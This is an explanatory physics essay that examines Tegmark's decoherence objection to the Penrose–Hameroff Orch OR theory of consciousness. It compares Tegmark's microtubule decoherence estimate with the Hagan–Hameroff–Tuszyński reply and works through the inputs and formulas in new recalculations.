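# Tegmark's decoherence objection to the Penrose–Hameroff theory of quantum consciousness

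## The Penrose–Hameroff theory and why decoherence threatens it

Orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR) is a theory of consciousness that the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff developed in the mid-1990s. They look for the basis of consciousness in microtubules inside neurons, the protein tubes that help cells keep their shape, whereas most neuroscientists look for it in the signals that pass between neurons. In their account, the proteins of these tubes enter quantum states that extend across many neurons. These states then collapse through a gravitational effect that standard physics does not include, and each collapse is a moment of experience.

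A well-known objection concerns how long the theory's quantum states could last in warm, wet tissue. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated about 10⁻¹³ seconds in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999). Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules* with an estimate of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. To interpret these estimates, one needs to know what destroys a quantum state and how long one must last for the theory to work.

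### Superposition, coherence and decoherence

A quantum object can be in a superposition, a state that combines two or more alternatives, such as two positions. This is different from having a single position that nobody knows. The alternatives keep a fixed phase relation, as two overlapping waves can, so they can interfere, making some outcomes more likely and cancelling others. Physicists call this fixed relation coherence. Quantum computers depend on it because their algorithms use interference.

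Decoherence is the loss of that relation when the surroundings come to carry information about which alternative holds. Tegmark's example is a colloid grain, a speck of matter small enough to stay suspended in water. Suppose the grain starts in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart. A water molecule heading for the first place bounces off if the grain is there and carries straight on if it is not. The molecule's path afterwards records where the grain is, whether or not anyone looks. For all practical purposes, this one collision destroys the superposition. Coherence survives only over distances shorter than the water molecule's quantum wavelength, about 0.03 nanometres at body temperature, because a collision cannot distinguish positions more finely than that.

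Physicists describe the grain by a density matrix, which in this case is a two-by-two table of numbers. In an equal superposition, all four entries have size ½. The two diagonal entries give the probabilities of finding the grain in each place, and the two off-diagonal entries represent its coherence. Decoherence drives the off-diagonal entries towards zero and leaves the diagonal ones unchanged. No measurement on the grain alone could then distinguish its state from ordinary fifty-fifty uncertainty.

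If the grain is moving, the same collisions slow it down, but much more gradually. Each molecule takes away only about *m/M* of the grain's momentum, where *m* is the mass of the molecule and *M* that of the grain. Friction therefore needs about *M/m* collisions to remove half of the grain's excess energy, whereas the first molecule carries away essentially all the information about its position. For a grain a billion times heavier than a water molecule, decoherence is about a billion times faster than friction. A process in the brain could therefore lose almost no energy and still lose its coherence almost at once. Tegmark suspects that people who thought brain processes were isolated enough for large-scale quantum behaviour sometimes confused decoherence with friction.

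### When a system counts as quantum

A system that decoheres quickly is not necessarily classical, because its internal processes may be faster, so Tegmark's test compares three timescales. The decoherence time is how long a given superposition stays coherent in given surroundings. The dynamical time is how long the system's own internal process takes, such as an orbit for a planet or a firing for a neuron. The dissipation time is how long friction and similar processes take to remove half of the system's excess energy.

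If a system's dynamical time is much shorter than its decoherence time, superpositions last long enough to affect what the system does, and the system is quantum. If decoherence is much faster than the internal process but dissipation is slower, the system is classical, like a planet or a pendulum. If dissipation is faster than the internal process, the surroundings dominate the system so much that it hardly makes sense to treat it as separate.

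Tegmark calls this classification crude and its boundaries blurred, but it implies that the size of a microtubule, or of a brain, does not by itself rule out Orch OR. For something the size of an atom, decoherence and dissipation take about equally long, which leaves no room for classical behaviour. For large objects, decoherence is much faster than dissipation, and the dynamical time normally falls between the two, so they behave classically. A large object could still behave quantum-mechanically if it were isolated well enough. The objection therefore depends on how the decoherence time compares with the dynamical time, which Tegmark takes to be between a hundredth of a second and one second for speech, thought and movement.

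### Microtubules and tubulin

A microtubule is a hollow cylinder about 24 nanometres wide. Its wall consists of thirteen parallel columns of the protein tubulin. Each column is a chain of dimers, which are pairs of nearly identical tubulin molecules joined end to end and about 8 nanometres long. Microtubules can be as short as a few hundred nanometres and apparently reach metres in the longest nerve fibres. They stiffen the cell and serve as tracks along which motor proteins carry cargo to the synapses.

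Hameroff had argued since the 1980s that microtubules also process information. Tubulin can change shape, and its electric charge can shift, so each dimer might act as a bit whose state depends on the states of its neighbours. In *Consciousness in the universe*, a review of their own theory, Hameroff and Penrose (2014) count about 10⁹ tubulins in a neuron. If each switched ten million times a second, one neuron could perform 10¹⁶ operations a second, the same figure they give for the whole brain when only synaptic signals are counted. The figure for one neuron is a potential capacity, and it assumes that the switching amounts to computation.

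Penrose and Hameroff have other reasons for choosing microtubules. Neurons do not divide, so their microtubules can stay assembled indefinitely, whereas other cells take theirs apart at every division. Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, also knew that anaesthetic gases, which remove consciousness but leave many other functions intact, bind in water-repelling pockets inside proteins, and tubulin has such pockets. Penrose had proposed in 1989 that something like a quantum computation in the brain ends in a physical collapse, but he had not identified a biological structure where this could happen. They began working together in the early 1990s.

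### From tubulin to a conscious moment

In the original version of Orch OR, the process begins with an electron in one of tubulin's water-repelling pockets. The protein's shape depends on the electron's position, so an electron in a superposition of two positions puts the protein in a superposition of two shapes.

The superposition then spreads as neighbouring tubulins interact electrically and become entangled, meaning that they share a single quantum state and none has its own. Hameroff and Penrose suppose that the superposition can also cross between neurons through gap junctions, small channels that join the interiors of adjacent cells. While it grows, it evolves smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics. They regard this phase as a quantum computation whose input, the signals arriving at the neuron's synapses, is the "orchestration" in the theory's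 name. In the founding paper, *Orchestrated reduction of quantum coherence in brain microtubules* (1996), they identified this growth with pre-conscious processing and said it could last up to 500 milliseconds.

Once enough tubulin has joined, the superposition reaches a gravitational threshold and collapses into a single pattern of tubulin states. This collapse is the conscious moment. The selected pattern then influences whether the neuron fires and how its synapses change, which is how experience would affect behaviour. The cycle repeats perhaps forty times a second, in step with the "gamma" rhythm that scalp electrodes record from the waking brain.

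Hameroff and Penrose later dropped the large changes of shape but kept the same sequence of steps. In their 2014 review, they rely instead on tubulin's dipoles, either shifts of charge or the magnetic orientation of electrons within the protein. These would move the atomic nuclei by only a few femtometres (10⁻¹⁵ metres).

### The gravitational threshold

Standard quantum mechanics has no such threshold. In textbooks, a superposition gives way to a single outcome when somebody measures it, but physicists have never agreed on what counts as a measurement. Decoherence explains why interference disappears, but Hameroff and Penrose regard it as a practical method that doesn't explain why one outcome occurs and not the other. Penrose's alternative is objective reduction, in which superpositions collapse by themselves, without requiring an observer or the environment.

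His argument, which he set out in *On Gravity's role in Quantum State Reduction* (1996), starts from general relativity. Mass curves spacetime, so a mass in two places at once would put spacetime itself into a superposition of two slightly different shapes. There is no exact way to match up the points of one shape with the points of the other, and Penrose concludes that the energy of the combined state is to some degree uncertain. An unstable atomic nucleus also has an uncertain energy, and it decays after a time that is shorter the larger the uncertainty. He gives the superposition a lifetime by the same rule:

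*t* ≈ *ħ/E*

Here *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and *t* is an average, like a half-life. Penrose (2026), in *On the Curiously Retro-causal Effects of Quantum State Reduction in Quantum Reality*, explains *E* with a thought experiment. Two identical copies of the body start exactly on top of each other, and one is pulled away until the distance between them equals the separation in the superposition. *E* is the energy that would be needed to do this if gravity were the only force between them. The physicist Lajos Diósi had earlier arrived at the same lifetime in a different way.

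A larger superposition collapses sooner because more displaced mass means more gravitational energy, and *E* stands in the denominator. The range is enormous. For one carbon nucleus, displaced by about its own width, *E* comes to some 10⁻⁴⁷ joules and the lifetime to about 10¹³ seconds, or 300,000 years. For a body of 10 kilograms, according to the review *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025), it is 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Penrose and Hameroff need something in between, and they get it by adding up nuclei. They compared the effect of shifting the tubulin protein as a whole, its atomic nuclei, and the separate protons and neutrons. The nuclei gave the largest energy, so they set the time. Hagan and colleagues, in the version of their reply that appeared in 2002, give the resulting trade-off:

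| Time to collapse | Tubulins in superposition | Neurons involved |
|---|---|---|
| 500 milliseconds | about 10⁹ | about 1,000 |
| 25 milliseconds | about 2 × 10¹⁰ | about 20,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ seconds | about 10¹⁴ | about 10⁸ |

In the first two rows, the time is inversely proportional to the number of tubulins, so twenty times as many tubulins take a twentieth of the time. By the same rule, the tubulin count in the last row should be 5 × 10¹⁴, so the listed figure is accurate only to an order of magnitude. The neuron counts are even less certain, because they assume that about a million tubulins take part in each neuron. That is 0.1 percent of the total that Hameroff and Penrose use, and nobody has measured that share. The 25-millisecond row matters most to Hameroff and Penrose because it matches one cycle of the gamma rhythm, and its tens of thousands of neurons match a common estimate for the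 size of the groups that work together in perception and thought.

Physicists don't know whether gravity collapses superpositions. Diósi's version implies that matter should warm up very slightly as its particles undergo many small collapses, and Penrose accepts that an underground experiment at Gran Sasso in Italy, published in 2021, appears to have ruled out that heating. He replies that his own version produces no heating, though it involves effects that seem to run backwards in time. Tegmark's objection does not depend on the answer, because even if the collapse threshold is real, a superposition in the brain has to stay coherent long enough to reach it.

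### What the theory requires

Hameroff and Penrose themselves require coherence to outlast the time to collapse. Their reason is that when tubulin becomes entangled with the water and ions around it, gravitational collapse still happens, but the random motion of the surroundings determines the outcome. The collapse also happens sooner, because the displaced mass of the water and ions counts towards *E* and may well supply most of it. Such a collapse would look exactly like the ordinary randomness of quantum mechanics, and the microtubule's computation could not influence it.

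That would defeat Penrose's purpose, because he wants a new physics of collapse to explain human understanding, which he believes is non-computable, meaning that no algorithm could reproduce it. In his view, the choice between outcomes must follow a law that is neither algorithmic nor random, and the effects of that law would appear only in an isolated superposition.

The version of Orch OR that Tegmark criticised requires coherence to last for tens to hundreds of milliseconds. As the table shows, a larger superposition collapses sooner, so it needs to stay coherent for less time. But enlarging the superposition also tends to shorten the decoherence time, because interactions with each additional particle can leave a record in the surroundings of which alternative holds.

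Hameroff and Penrose took this approach in 2014. They proposed that the rhythm of conscious moments might be a beat frequency, the slow pulse that results when two fast oscillations differ slightly in frequency. Vibrations at 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz, for example, would beat forty times a second. Each collapse could then take as little as 10⁻⁸ seconds, and coherence would have to hold for only about a ten-millionth of a second. They estimate that this would involve 10⁹ neurons, or one percent of the brain. But by the proportion behind their earlier figures, a collapse in 10⁻⁸ seconds requires about 5 × 10¹⁶ tubulins. At a million per neuron, half of all the neurons in the brain would have to be in a single coherent state. For one percent of neurons to be enough, the share of tubulin taking part in each would have to rise from 0.1 percent to five percent.

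## Two calculations of how long a microtubule superposition lasts

Tegmark calculated decoherence times for two systems, a whole neuron and an electrical disturbance traveling along a microtubule. Only the microtubule calculation bears directly on Orch OR, but the neuron calculation is simpler and shows how the method works.

### A neuron in superposition

If thoughts correspond to patterns of firing neurons, a brain in a superposition of two thoughts would contain neurons in a superposition of firing and resting. These two states differ in the positions of certain ions. The inside of a resting neuron is about 0.07 volts lower than the outside. When the neuron fires, channels in its membrane open and positively charged sodium ions rush in until the inside is about 0.03 volts higher than the outside.

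To count these ions, Tegmark treats the membrane as a capacitor, two layers of opposite charge with a thin gap between them. The number of ions that must cross to change the voltage is

*N* = *A* ε₀ Δ*U* / (*q h*)

Here *A* is the area of membrane through which ions can pass, ε₀ is the electric constant (8.85 × 10⁻¹² farads per metre), Δ*U* is the change in voltage, *q* is the charge of one ion and *h* is the thickness of the membrane. Tegmark's example is an axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's signal, 10 centimetres long and 10 micrometres wide. An insulating sheath covers all but a thousandth of its surface, which leaves about 3 × 10⁻⁹ square metres bare. With a voltage change of 0.1 volts and a membrane 8 nanometres thick, the formula gives about two million ions, and he uses the round figure of 10⁶. The number could differ by a few orders of magnitude for other plausible axons.

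If the neuron is both firing and resting, each of those million ions is both inside and outside the membrane, in positions about 10 nanometres apart. He considers three ways in which the surroundings could record where the ions are:

- Collisions with other ions destroy the superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.
- Collisions with water molecules also take about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Water molecules are electrically neutral, so they deflect an ion less easily than another ion does, but they are about 5,000 times as common.
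- The electrical pull of nearby ions takes about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, without any collision.

The times are this short mainly because so many ions are involved. A single ion would stay coherent for about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, but the neuron's superposition ends as soon as something records the position of any one of the million ions. A neuron takes at least 10⁻⁴ seconds to fire, 10¹⁵ times the longest of the three estimates, so even large errors in the inputs would not change the conclusion.

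Hagan and colleagues agree that superpositions of firing and resting are unlikely, but they point out that Orch OR does not use them. From the same result, Tegmark also argues that if conscious perceptions correspond to firing patterns, any quantum system elsewhere in the brain would decohere as soon as it communicated with the neurons. But in Orch OR, the tubulin collapses into a definite pattern before it affects firing. Tegmark's argument would count against the theory only if microtubules influenced the neuron while still in superposition.

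### How an ion decoheres something it never touches

For the microtubule, Tegmark considered only the electrical influence of ions in the surrounding fluid. He left out collisions with water because some theorists had argued that the water around a microtubule is ordered and forms part of the quantum system. He doubted this for the water outside the tube but accepted it for the sake of argument.

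Suppose a charge is in a superposition of two positions and an ion sits some distance away. The electrical energy of the pair differs slightly between the two alternatives, which makes their phases drift apart. If the ion were at one exact point, the phases would drift at a single rate. The alternatives would still have a definite phase relation, though a shifted one, and could still interfere.

A real ion has some spread in its position, and each position within that spread produces a slightly different phase drift. Once these drifts differ by about one radian, roughly a sixth of a cycle, the interference averages out. The average force between the charge and the ion changes their momentum and shifts the phase, but only the variation of the force across the ion's spread of positions destroys coherence. Tegmark calls this a tidal effect, because ocean tides also depend on how the Moon's pull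 varies from place to place. Equivalently, the two alternatives push the ion by slightly different amounts, so its motion comes to record which alternative holds.

The variation in an electrical force falls with the cube of the distance. For *N* elementary charges displaced together by a separation *s*, at a distance *a* from an ion whose position has a spread Δ*x*, the drifts differ by one radian after a time

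τ ≈ *ħ a³* / (*N g q² s* Δ*x*)

Tegmark takes the smallest spread that the uncertainty principle allows for an ion at body temperature, Δ*x* ≈ *ħ*/√(*mkT*), or about 0.008 nanometres for sodium. A wider spread would cause faster decoherence, so this choice favours the quantum theories. Putting it into the formula cancels *ħ* and gives

τ ≈ *a³* √(*mkT*) / (*N g q² s*)

The symbols have these meanings:

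- τ is the decoherence time.
- *a* is the distance from the charges in superposition to the nearest ion in the surroundings.
- *m* is the mass of that ion.
- *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, which converts temperature into energy.
- *T* is the absolute temperature, about 310 kelvin in the body.
- *N* is the number of elementary charges in superposition.
- *g* is Coulomb's constant, 9 × 10⁹ newton square metres per square coulomb, which sets the strength of electrical forces.
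- *q* is the elementary charge, 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs.
- *s* is the separation between the two positions in the superposition.

### The microtubule estimate

Tegmark applied this formula to a kink, using a model that Satarić, Tuszyński and Žakula published in 1993. Each tubulin dimer has a dipole moment, meaning its positive and negative charges are displaced from each other. In the model, the dipoles along a stretch of microtubule point the same way, and a kink is a boundary where their direction reverses. It is a few dimers wide and can travel along the tube at more than a metre per second.

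Tegmark calculates the charge from calcium ions, each with two positive charges. The model has 18 of them on each of the microtubule's 13 filaments, for a total of 468 elementary charges. He doubles this to about 940 because the polarization reverses across the kink, so *N* is roughly 10³. For a superposition that spans many dimers, he takes the separation to be at least the microtubule's width, 24 nanometres. He estimates the distance to the nearest ion as the same 24 nanometres plus about 2 nanometres, his figure for the typical gap between ions in the fluid, and then ignores the small addition.

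With *a* and *s* both equal to 24 nanometres, *a³/s* is 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ square metres. For a sodium ion, √(*mkT*) is about 1.3 × 10⁻²³ kilogram metres per second, and *gq²* is 2.3 × 10⁻²⁸ joule-metres. The result is

τ ≈ (5.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ × 1.3 × 10⁻²³) / (10³ × 2.3 × 10⁻²⁸) ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds

Tegmark rounds this up to 10⁻¹³ seconds. A kink takes about 5 × 10⁻⁷ seconds to cross a short microtubule, so it would lose coherence millions of times faster than it crosses.

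This is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. The derivation works well when *s* is much smaller than *a*, but here they are equal. On the other hand, Tegmark counts only the nearest ion, and about a thousand others are only slightly further away and would speed up the decoherence. He also says that reducing the kink's charge to a small fraction of one elementary charge would not change his conclusion. With *N* = 1, the formula gives 3 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds, still far too short for thought.

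### A kink or a protein shape

Hagan and colleagues object that Tegmark analysed the wrong superposition. In Orch OR, each tubulin is in a superposition of two shapes, and the theory does not require a kink to be in two places along the tube. *Nonlinear Dynamics of Dipoles in Microtubules* (2016) describes the kink model as a classical, not quantum, account of how energy moves along a microtubule. Tuszyński, one of the model's three creators, was also one of the three people who wrote the reply to Tegmark.

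They are right about Orch OR, but they go too far when they add that nobody had investigated a model like the one Tegmark criticised. The physicists Nick Mavromatos and Dimitri Nanopoulos had studied quantum states of such excitations in microtubules, and Tegmark cites their work. The reply itself quotes the two physicists' decoherence time of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ seconds for a kink state similar to Tegmark's.

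The mismatch also doesn't show that Orch OR's own superpositions last any longer. A superposition of protein shapes still displaces charge in a fluid full of ions, and Hagan and colleagues agree that decoherence is just as critical for it. They therefore keep Tegmark's method but change its inputs.

### The recalculation

| Input | Tegmark's estimate | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| What is in superposition | Position of a kink | Shape of tubulin |
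| Source of the electric force | Net charge, *N* ≈ 10³ | Dipole moment, 337 debye |
| Dielectric constant | 1 (empty space) | 10 |
| Distance to nearest ion (*a*) | About 24 nm | About 14 nm |
| Separation (*s*) | 24 nm | Femtometres |
| Decoherence time | 10⁻¹³ seconds | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds |

The argument for using a dipole is that tubulin attracts ions of opposite charge, which largely cancel its own charge within about a nanometre. Hagan and colleagues also criticise Tegmark for counting the calcium ions but leaving out the negative charges on the protein, and for treating a dipole moment, which is a charge multiplied by a length, as if it were a charge. Defining the polarization as dipole moment per unit length would have corrected the units, but he would still have obtained his figure by adding up charges.

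The value of 337 debye (one debye is about 3.3 × 10⁻³⁰ coulomb-metres) comes from a computer calculation based on tubulin's atomic structure. The whole dipole moment is 1,714 debye, but most of it points across the microtubule, and the reply uses only the part that points along it. Using the whole moment would make the decoherence time about five times shorter. The calculation also omits tubulin's flexible tail, which carries much of the protein's negative charge.

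The dielectric constant measures how much a material weakens electric forces. Tegmark's formula uses the value for empty space, whereas the value for water can reach about 80. Hagan and colleagues chose 10 as a cautious value for the fluid inside a cell. They also corrected the distance to the nearest ion by measuring it from the centre of the microtubule, so that it includes the microtubule's radius of 12 nanometres instead of its full width. This correction shortens the calculated lifetime of the superposition, because a closer ion causes faster decoherence.

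The new separation, a shift of each atomic nucleus by about its own width, sets the gravitational collapse time in Orch OR. Hameroff and Penrose later put this distance at 2.5 femtometres for carbon. The reply also uses a length of this order, roughly ten million times smaller than Tegmark's, in the formula for electrical decoherence, and this second use needs its own justification.

With a dipole in place of a net charge, the formula becomes

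τ ≈ 4πε *a⁴* √(*mkT*) / (3 *q p s*)

Here *p* is the dipole moment and ε is the electric constant multiplied by the dielectric constant. A further factor depends on the angles between the dipole, the displacement and the direction of the ion, and Hagan and colleagues take it to be about one. The distance now appears to the fourth power because a dipole's influence weakens faster with distance than a single charge's. Their result, 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, is eight or nine orders of magnitude longer than Tegmark's, but still 250 to 2,500 times shorter than the 25 milliseconds that the original theory requires.

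### Which change lengthens the time

*The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop* (2026), which retells the dispute, lists the corrections to separation, charge and dielectric constant together, but their effects differ greatly in size. The breakdown below is a new calculation, not taken from either side's paper. It starts from the unrounded 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds and applies the corrections one at a time.

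| Change | Effect on the time | Time after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Dipole in place of net charge | × 1,100 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds |
| *a* from 24 to 14 nm | × 0.12 | 4 × 10⁻¹² seconds |
| Dielectric constant from 1 to 10 | × 10 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds |
| *s* from 24 nm to femtometres | × 240,000 to 2,400,000 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds |

The effects of the shorter distance and the higher dielectric constant almost cancel. Of the roughly nine orders of magnitude in total, the separation contributes about six and the dipole about three. The separation's share would be the same in any order of calculation, because both formulas divide by *s*.

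The last row is calculated backwards from the published range of times, which corresponds to separations of 10 to 100 femtometres. If *s* is 2.5 femtometres, the dipole formula gives 4 × 10⁻⁴ seconds, slightly longer than the published figures. At that value, the separation accounts for seven of the ten orders of magnitude of difference.

Even the dipole's contribution comes partly from describing a different object. Tegmark's charge belongs to a full ring of thirteen filaments, whereas 337 debye is the moment of a single dimer. If the dipoles of thirteen dimers acted together, this step would lengthen the time by a factor of about 90 instead of 1,100.

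Rosa and Faber, two researchers in Brazil, made a similar check in *Quantum Models of Mind*. They put Tegmark's distance and separation back into the dipole formula and obtained about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. They left out the higher dielectric constant but kept the longer distance, so their inputs give nearly the same 4 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds before rounding. Their paper is not a reliable source for more than this, because its results table gives 10⁻¹⁶ seconds for a dipole and does not explain the difference.

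The choice of separation matters even for the less demanding 2014 version of Orch OR, which requires coherence to last about 10⁻⁷ seconds. With a separation of 24 nanometres, the reply's own formula gives a time about 2,500 times too short. To reach 10⁻⁷ seconds, the separation could be no more than about 0.01 nanometres, roughly a tenth of the width of an atom. The 25 milliseconds of the original version would require a separation of 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, much smaller than a proton, so a small separation is not enough for that version without some further protection from the surroundings.

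## Whether the longer estimate holds up

Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from one input, the separation, which is femtometres in the reply and 24 nanometres in Tegmark's calculation. The reply's reasoning justifies the smaller value for gravity but not for electrical decoherence.

### How far the charges move

Hagan and colleagues start from a change of shape that shifts tubulin's mass by about 0.2 nanometres, a tenth of the radius of one of its two halves. They get from there to femtometres by considering the gravitational energy of separating two copies of an atomic nucleus. This energy reaches its full order of magnitude once the copies are one nuclear width apart, and moving them further apart, even to infinity, adds little. One nuclear width is therefore a good enough separation for calculating the collapse time.

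Electrical decoherence does not level off in this way. The dipole formula divides by *s*, so *s* has to be the distance the charges actually move. In the reply's change of shape, they move 0.2 nanometres, about 40,000 times the width of a carbon nucleus. With this value and the reply's other inputs, the formula gives a decoherence time of about 5 × 10⁻⁹ seconds. That is twenty times too short for the 2014 version of Orch OR and five million times too short for the original.

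Hameroff and Penrose's later version avoids large changes of shape, and its nuclei move only femtometres. But if shifting electrons change the dipole, they carry charge much farther than the nuclei do. For one electron moving 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom, Tegmark's formula gives a decoherence time of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ seconds, even with the reply's longer distance to the nearest ion (14 nanometres) and its dielectric constant of 10. Hameroff and Penrose's other option, the magnetic orientation of electrons, need not displace any charge, so neither side's formula applies to it.

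### How close the ions are

The reply treats tubulin as a dipole because nearby ions screen its net charge. Tegmark had considered this screening and deliberately left it out, because the ions that do the screening are the closest ones, which cause the fastest decoherence.

The 14-nanometre distance is also hard to defend for a single protein. Hagan and colleagues measure from the central axis of the microtubule, which makes sense for a kink whose charge is spread around the whole tube. But a tubulin dimer sits in the wall, which is about 5 nanometres thick and has fluid beside it. The nearest ion is about 4.5 nanometres from the middle of the wall if the gap between ions is still 2 nanometres. Distance enters the dipole formula to the fourth power, so this change alone would shorten the decoherence time by a factor of about 90. That factor is uncertain because the formula assumes that the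 ion is further away than the dipole is long, and a dimer is 8 nanometres long.

### From one tubulin to billions

The reply's estimate of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds applies to one tubulin. Orch OR needs at least a billion tubulins in a single superposition, and if any one of them leaves a record of its state in its surroundings, the whole superposition loses coherence.

How much this shortens the decoherence time depends on how coherence decays. With a motionless ion, as in Tegmark's microtubule formula, the loss grows with the square of time, so the decoherence time for *N* tubulins with independent surroundings falls by a factor of √*N*. With random collisions, the loss proceeds at a steady rate and the decoherence time falls by a factor of *N*, as it did for the million ions in Tegmark's neuron. The table, a new calculation, applies both rules to the reply's most favourable figure, 10⁻⁴ seconds.

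| Tubulins in superposition | Time to gravitational collapse | Decoherence time, √*N* rule | Decoherence time, *N* rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10⁸ seconds | 10⁻⁴ seconds | 10⁻⁴ seconds |
| 2 × 10¹⁰ | 25 milliseconds | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds |
| 5 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁸ seconds | 4 × 10⁻¹³ seconds | 2 × 10⁻²¹ seconds |

Under the *N* rule, a larger superposition does not help, because both times shrink by the same factor. Under the √*N* rule it helps a little, but the two times would be equal only at about 10²⁵ tubulins. A brain with 10¹¹ neurons and 10⁹ tubulins in each has 10²⁰ tubulins in total.

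This seems to me the most serious problem for the longer estimate, because it remains even if every input in the reply is right. Some superpositions escape it because both alternatives affect the surroundings in the same way. The tubulin patterns in Orch OR would have to be of this kind, and nobody has shown that they are.

### Temperature and moving ions

Hagan and colleagues also object that Tegmark's formula depends on temperature in the wrong way. His decoherence time is proportional to √*T*, so it falls to zero at absolute zero, yet laboratories cool quantum devices to preserve their coherence. This happens because he assumes the smallest spread in the ion's position that the uncertainty principle allows. A colder ion has a narrower range of momentum, so this minimum spread is larger and the calculated decoherence time is shorter.

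At body temperature, an ion's position is much less certain than this minimum of 0.008 nanometres. With a spread of 2 nanometres, the typical gap between ions, the decoherence time would be about 250 times shorter. Tegmark's formula is therefore closer to an upper limit on that time. An upper limit can rise with temperature while the actual time falls.

Rosa and Faber show that Tegmark's approximation fails in extreme cold, once the minimum spread exceeds the distance to the ion. Their replacement gives a decoherence time proportional to 1/*T* for a charge and to 1/*T*^1.5 for a dipole, so coherence does last longer in the cold. For a sodium ion 14 nanometres away, the approximation fails only below about a ten-thousandth of a kelvin, so this does not affect the estimate for a living brain.

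A better objection is that Tegmark's derivation ignores any movement of the ion or the microtubule while coherence decays. Hagan and colleagues point out that this is no longer justified for times as long as theirs, and they count it against Tegmark, but it weakens their own figure more. A sodium ion travels only about 0.01 nanometres in 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, but in 10⁻⁵ seconds it can diffuse a few hundred nanometres through water, many times the fixed distance in the formula. This motion would average out some of the phase drift, but it would also make the ion's position far less certain, so the true decoherence time could be longer or shorter.

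Dewan (2026), in *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media*, argues that Tegmark assumed surroundings without memory, in which the force at one moment is unrelated to the force at the next. If the forces stay correlated for a time τ_c, Dewan's decoherence time is √(τ_c τ_T), where τ_T is the decoherence time without memory. This correction fits Tegmark's collision estimates better than his microtubule estimate, which already includes the slow initial loss of coherence that memory produces.

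Dewan gives no figure for microtubules. If τ_T is 10⁻¹³ seconds, coherence for 10⁻⁷ seconds would require forces that stay correlated for a tenth of a second, and coherence for 25 milliseconds would require forces that stay correlated for about 200 years. Dewan puts the memory of water at 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹³ seconds and suggests that it could be several orders of magnitude longer around microtubules.

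### Whether tubulin can switch

In a separate criticism, McKemmish, Reimers and colleagues argued in 2009 that tubulin could not do what the theory requires even without decoherence. The known change in tubulin's shape depends on GTP, a molecule that releases energy when it splits. Tubulin splits its GTP soon after joining a microtubule and cannot replace it until the microtubule comes apart. Hameroff and Penrose were attracted to neuronal microtubules for their stability, but that stability prevents the tubulin from replacing its GTP.

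The switching rates that Hameroff and Penrose have suggested would also require far more energy than the brain uses. Splitting one GTP molecule releases roughly 0.4 electronvolts. If each of the 10¹⁶ operations a second that they attribute to a neuron required splitting one GTP molecule, 10¹¹ neurons would use more than 60 million watts, compared with about 20 watts for a human brain.

Hameroff and Penrose replied in 2014 that switching between dipole states needs neither GTP nor a large change of shape. This answers the energy objection, but it leaves the theory dependent on electronic states that nobody has shown to stay coherent for as long as the theory requires.

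### Proposed protection

Hagan and colleagues suggest several ways a cell might protect its superpositions. One is a supply of energy that outpaces decoherence, as in a laser, which stays coherent at room temperature. The idea goes back to the physicist Herbert Fröhlich, who proposed in 1968 that molecules supplied with energy could channel it into a single shared vibration. But a laser's energy supply keeps many oscillations in step; it does not restore a superposition once information about which alternative holds has reached the surroundings.

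In 2009, Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues also examined Fröhlich's mechanism and concluded that a weak form might occur in cells but that the coherent form would need conditions no living tissue could provide. Hameroff and Penrose replied that this analysis treated a microtubule as a single line of tubulins, whereas an earlier simulation of a two-dimensional lattice had found the expected resonances. However, that simulation did not provide a measured coherence time.

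Another suggestion involves ordered water, which might reduce collisions. Hagan and colleagues cite neutron-scattering studies that found several layers of it on surfaces like those of the cell's scaffolding. But Tegmark had already left collisions with water out of his microtubule estimate, so ordered water would lengthen his estimated decoherence time only if it kept ions away.

Actin, another protein of the cell's scaffolding, can form a gel around bundles of microtubules. Hagan and colleagues suppose that the gel and its ordered water keep the surroundings hundreds of nanometres away, which raises their estimate to 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds. This is the only figure in their reply that reaches the 25 milliseconds of the original theory. They cite evidence that actin gels form in neurons and that gelation accompanies neurotransmitter release, but none that the gels exclude ions, and the pores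 of an actin gel are much wider than an ion.

They also use the gel to answer Tegmark's argument that any hidden quantum system would decohere as soon as it communicated with neurons. They say the gel isolates the microtubules during the quantum computation, then liquefies to let signals in and out. They describe these cycles as rapid but give no rate, and the original theory requires about forty a second.

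Finally, Hagan and colleagues suggest that microtubules might correct quantum errors, with the computation running along the tube and the correction running around it in spirals. Engineers use error correction in quantum computers, but it requires operations that detect and repair errors faster than they accumulate. Hagan and colleagues point to the geometry of the microtubule lattice but do not identify a process that would carry out those operations.

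### Quantum theories that need less coherence

Even if Tegmark's figures are right, they do not rule out every quantum theory of the mind. In the physicist Henry Stapp's theory, the uncertain positions of calcium ions at synapses could put the brain into a superposition of many patterns of activity, and a collapse connected with consciousness selects one. Decoherence stops the patterns from interfering but does not select one, so fast decoherence does not by itself refute the theory.

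Rosa and Faber go further and make decoherence part of their explanation. They reject gravitational collapse and propose that each moment of consciousness occurs when the surroundings destroy a brief superposition. They acknowledge that this gives up Penrose's non-computable element.

The physicist Matthew Fisher's proposal relies on the spins of phosphorus nuclei, which ordinary electrical forces barely disturb. *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop* reports his estimates that these spins could store quantum information for about one second in solution and 10⁵ seconds inside a Posner molecule, a small cluster of calcium and phosphate. His proposal does not specify how fast the brain would process that information.

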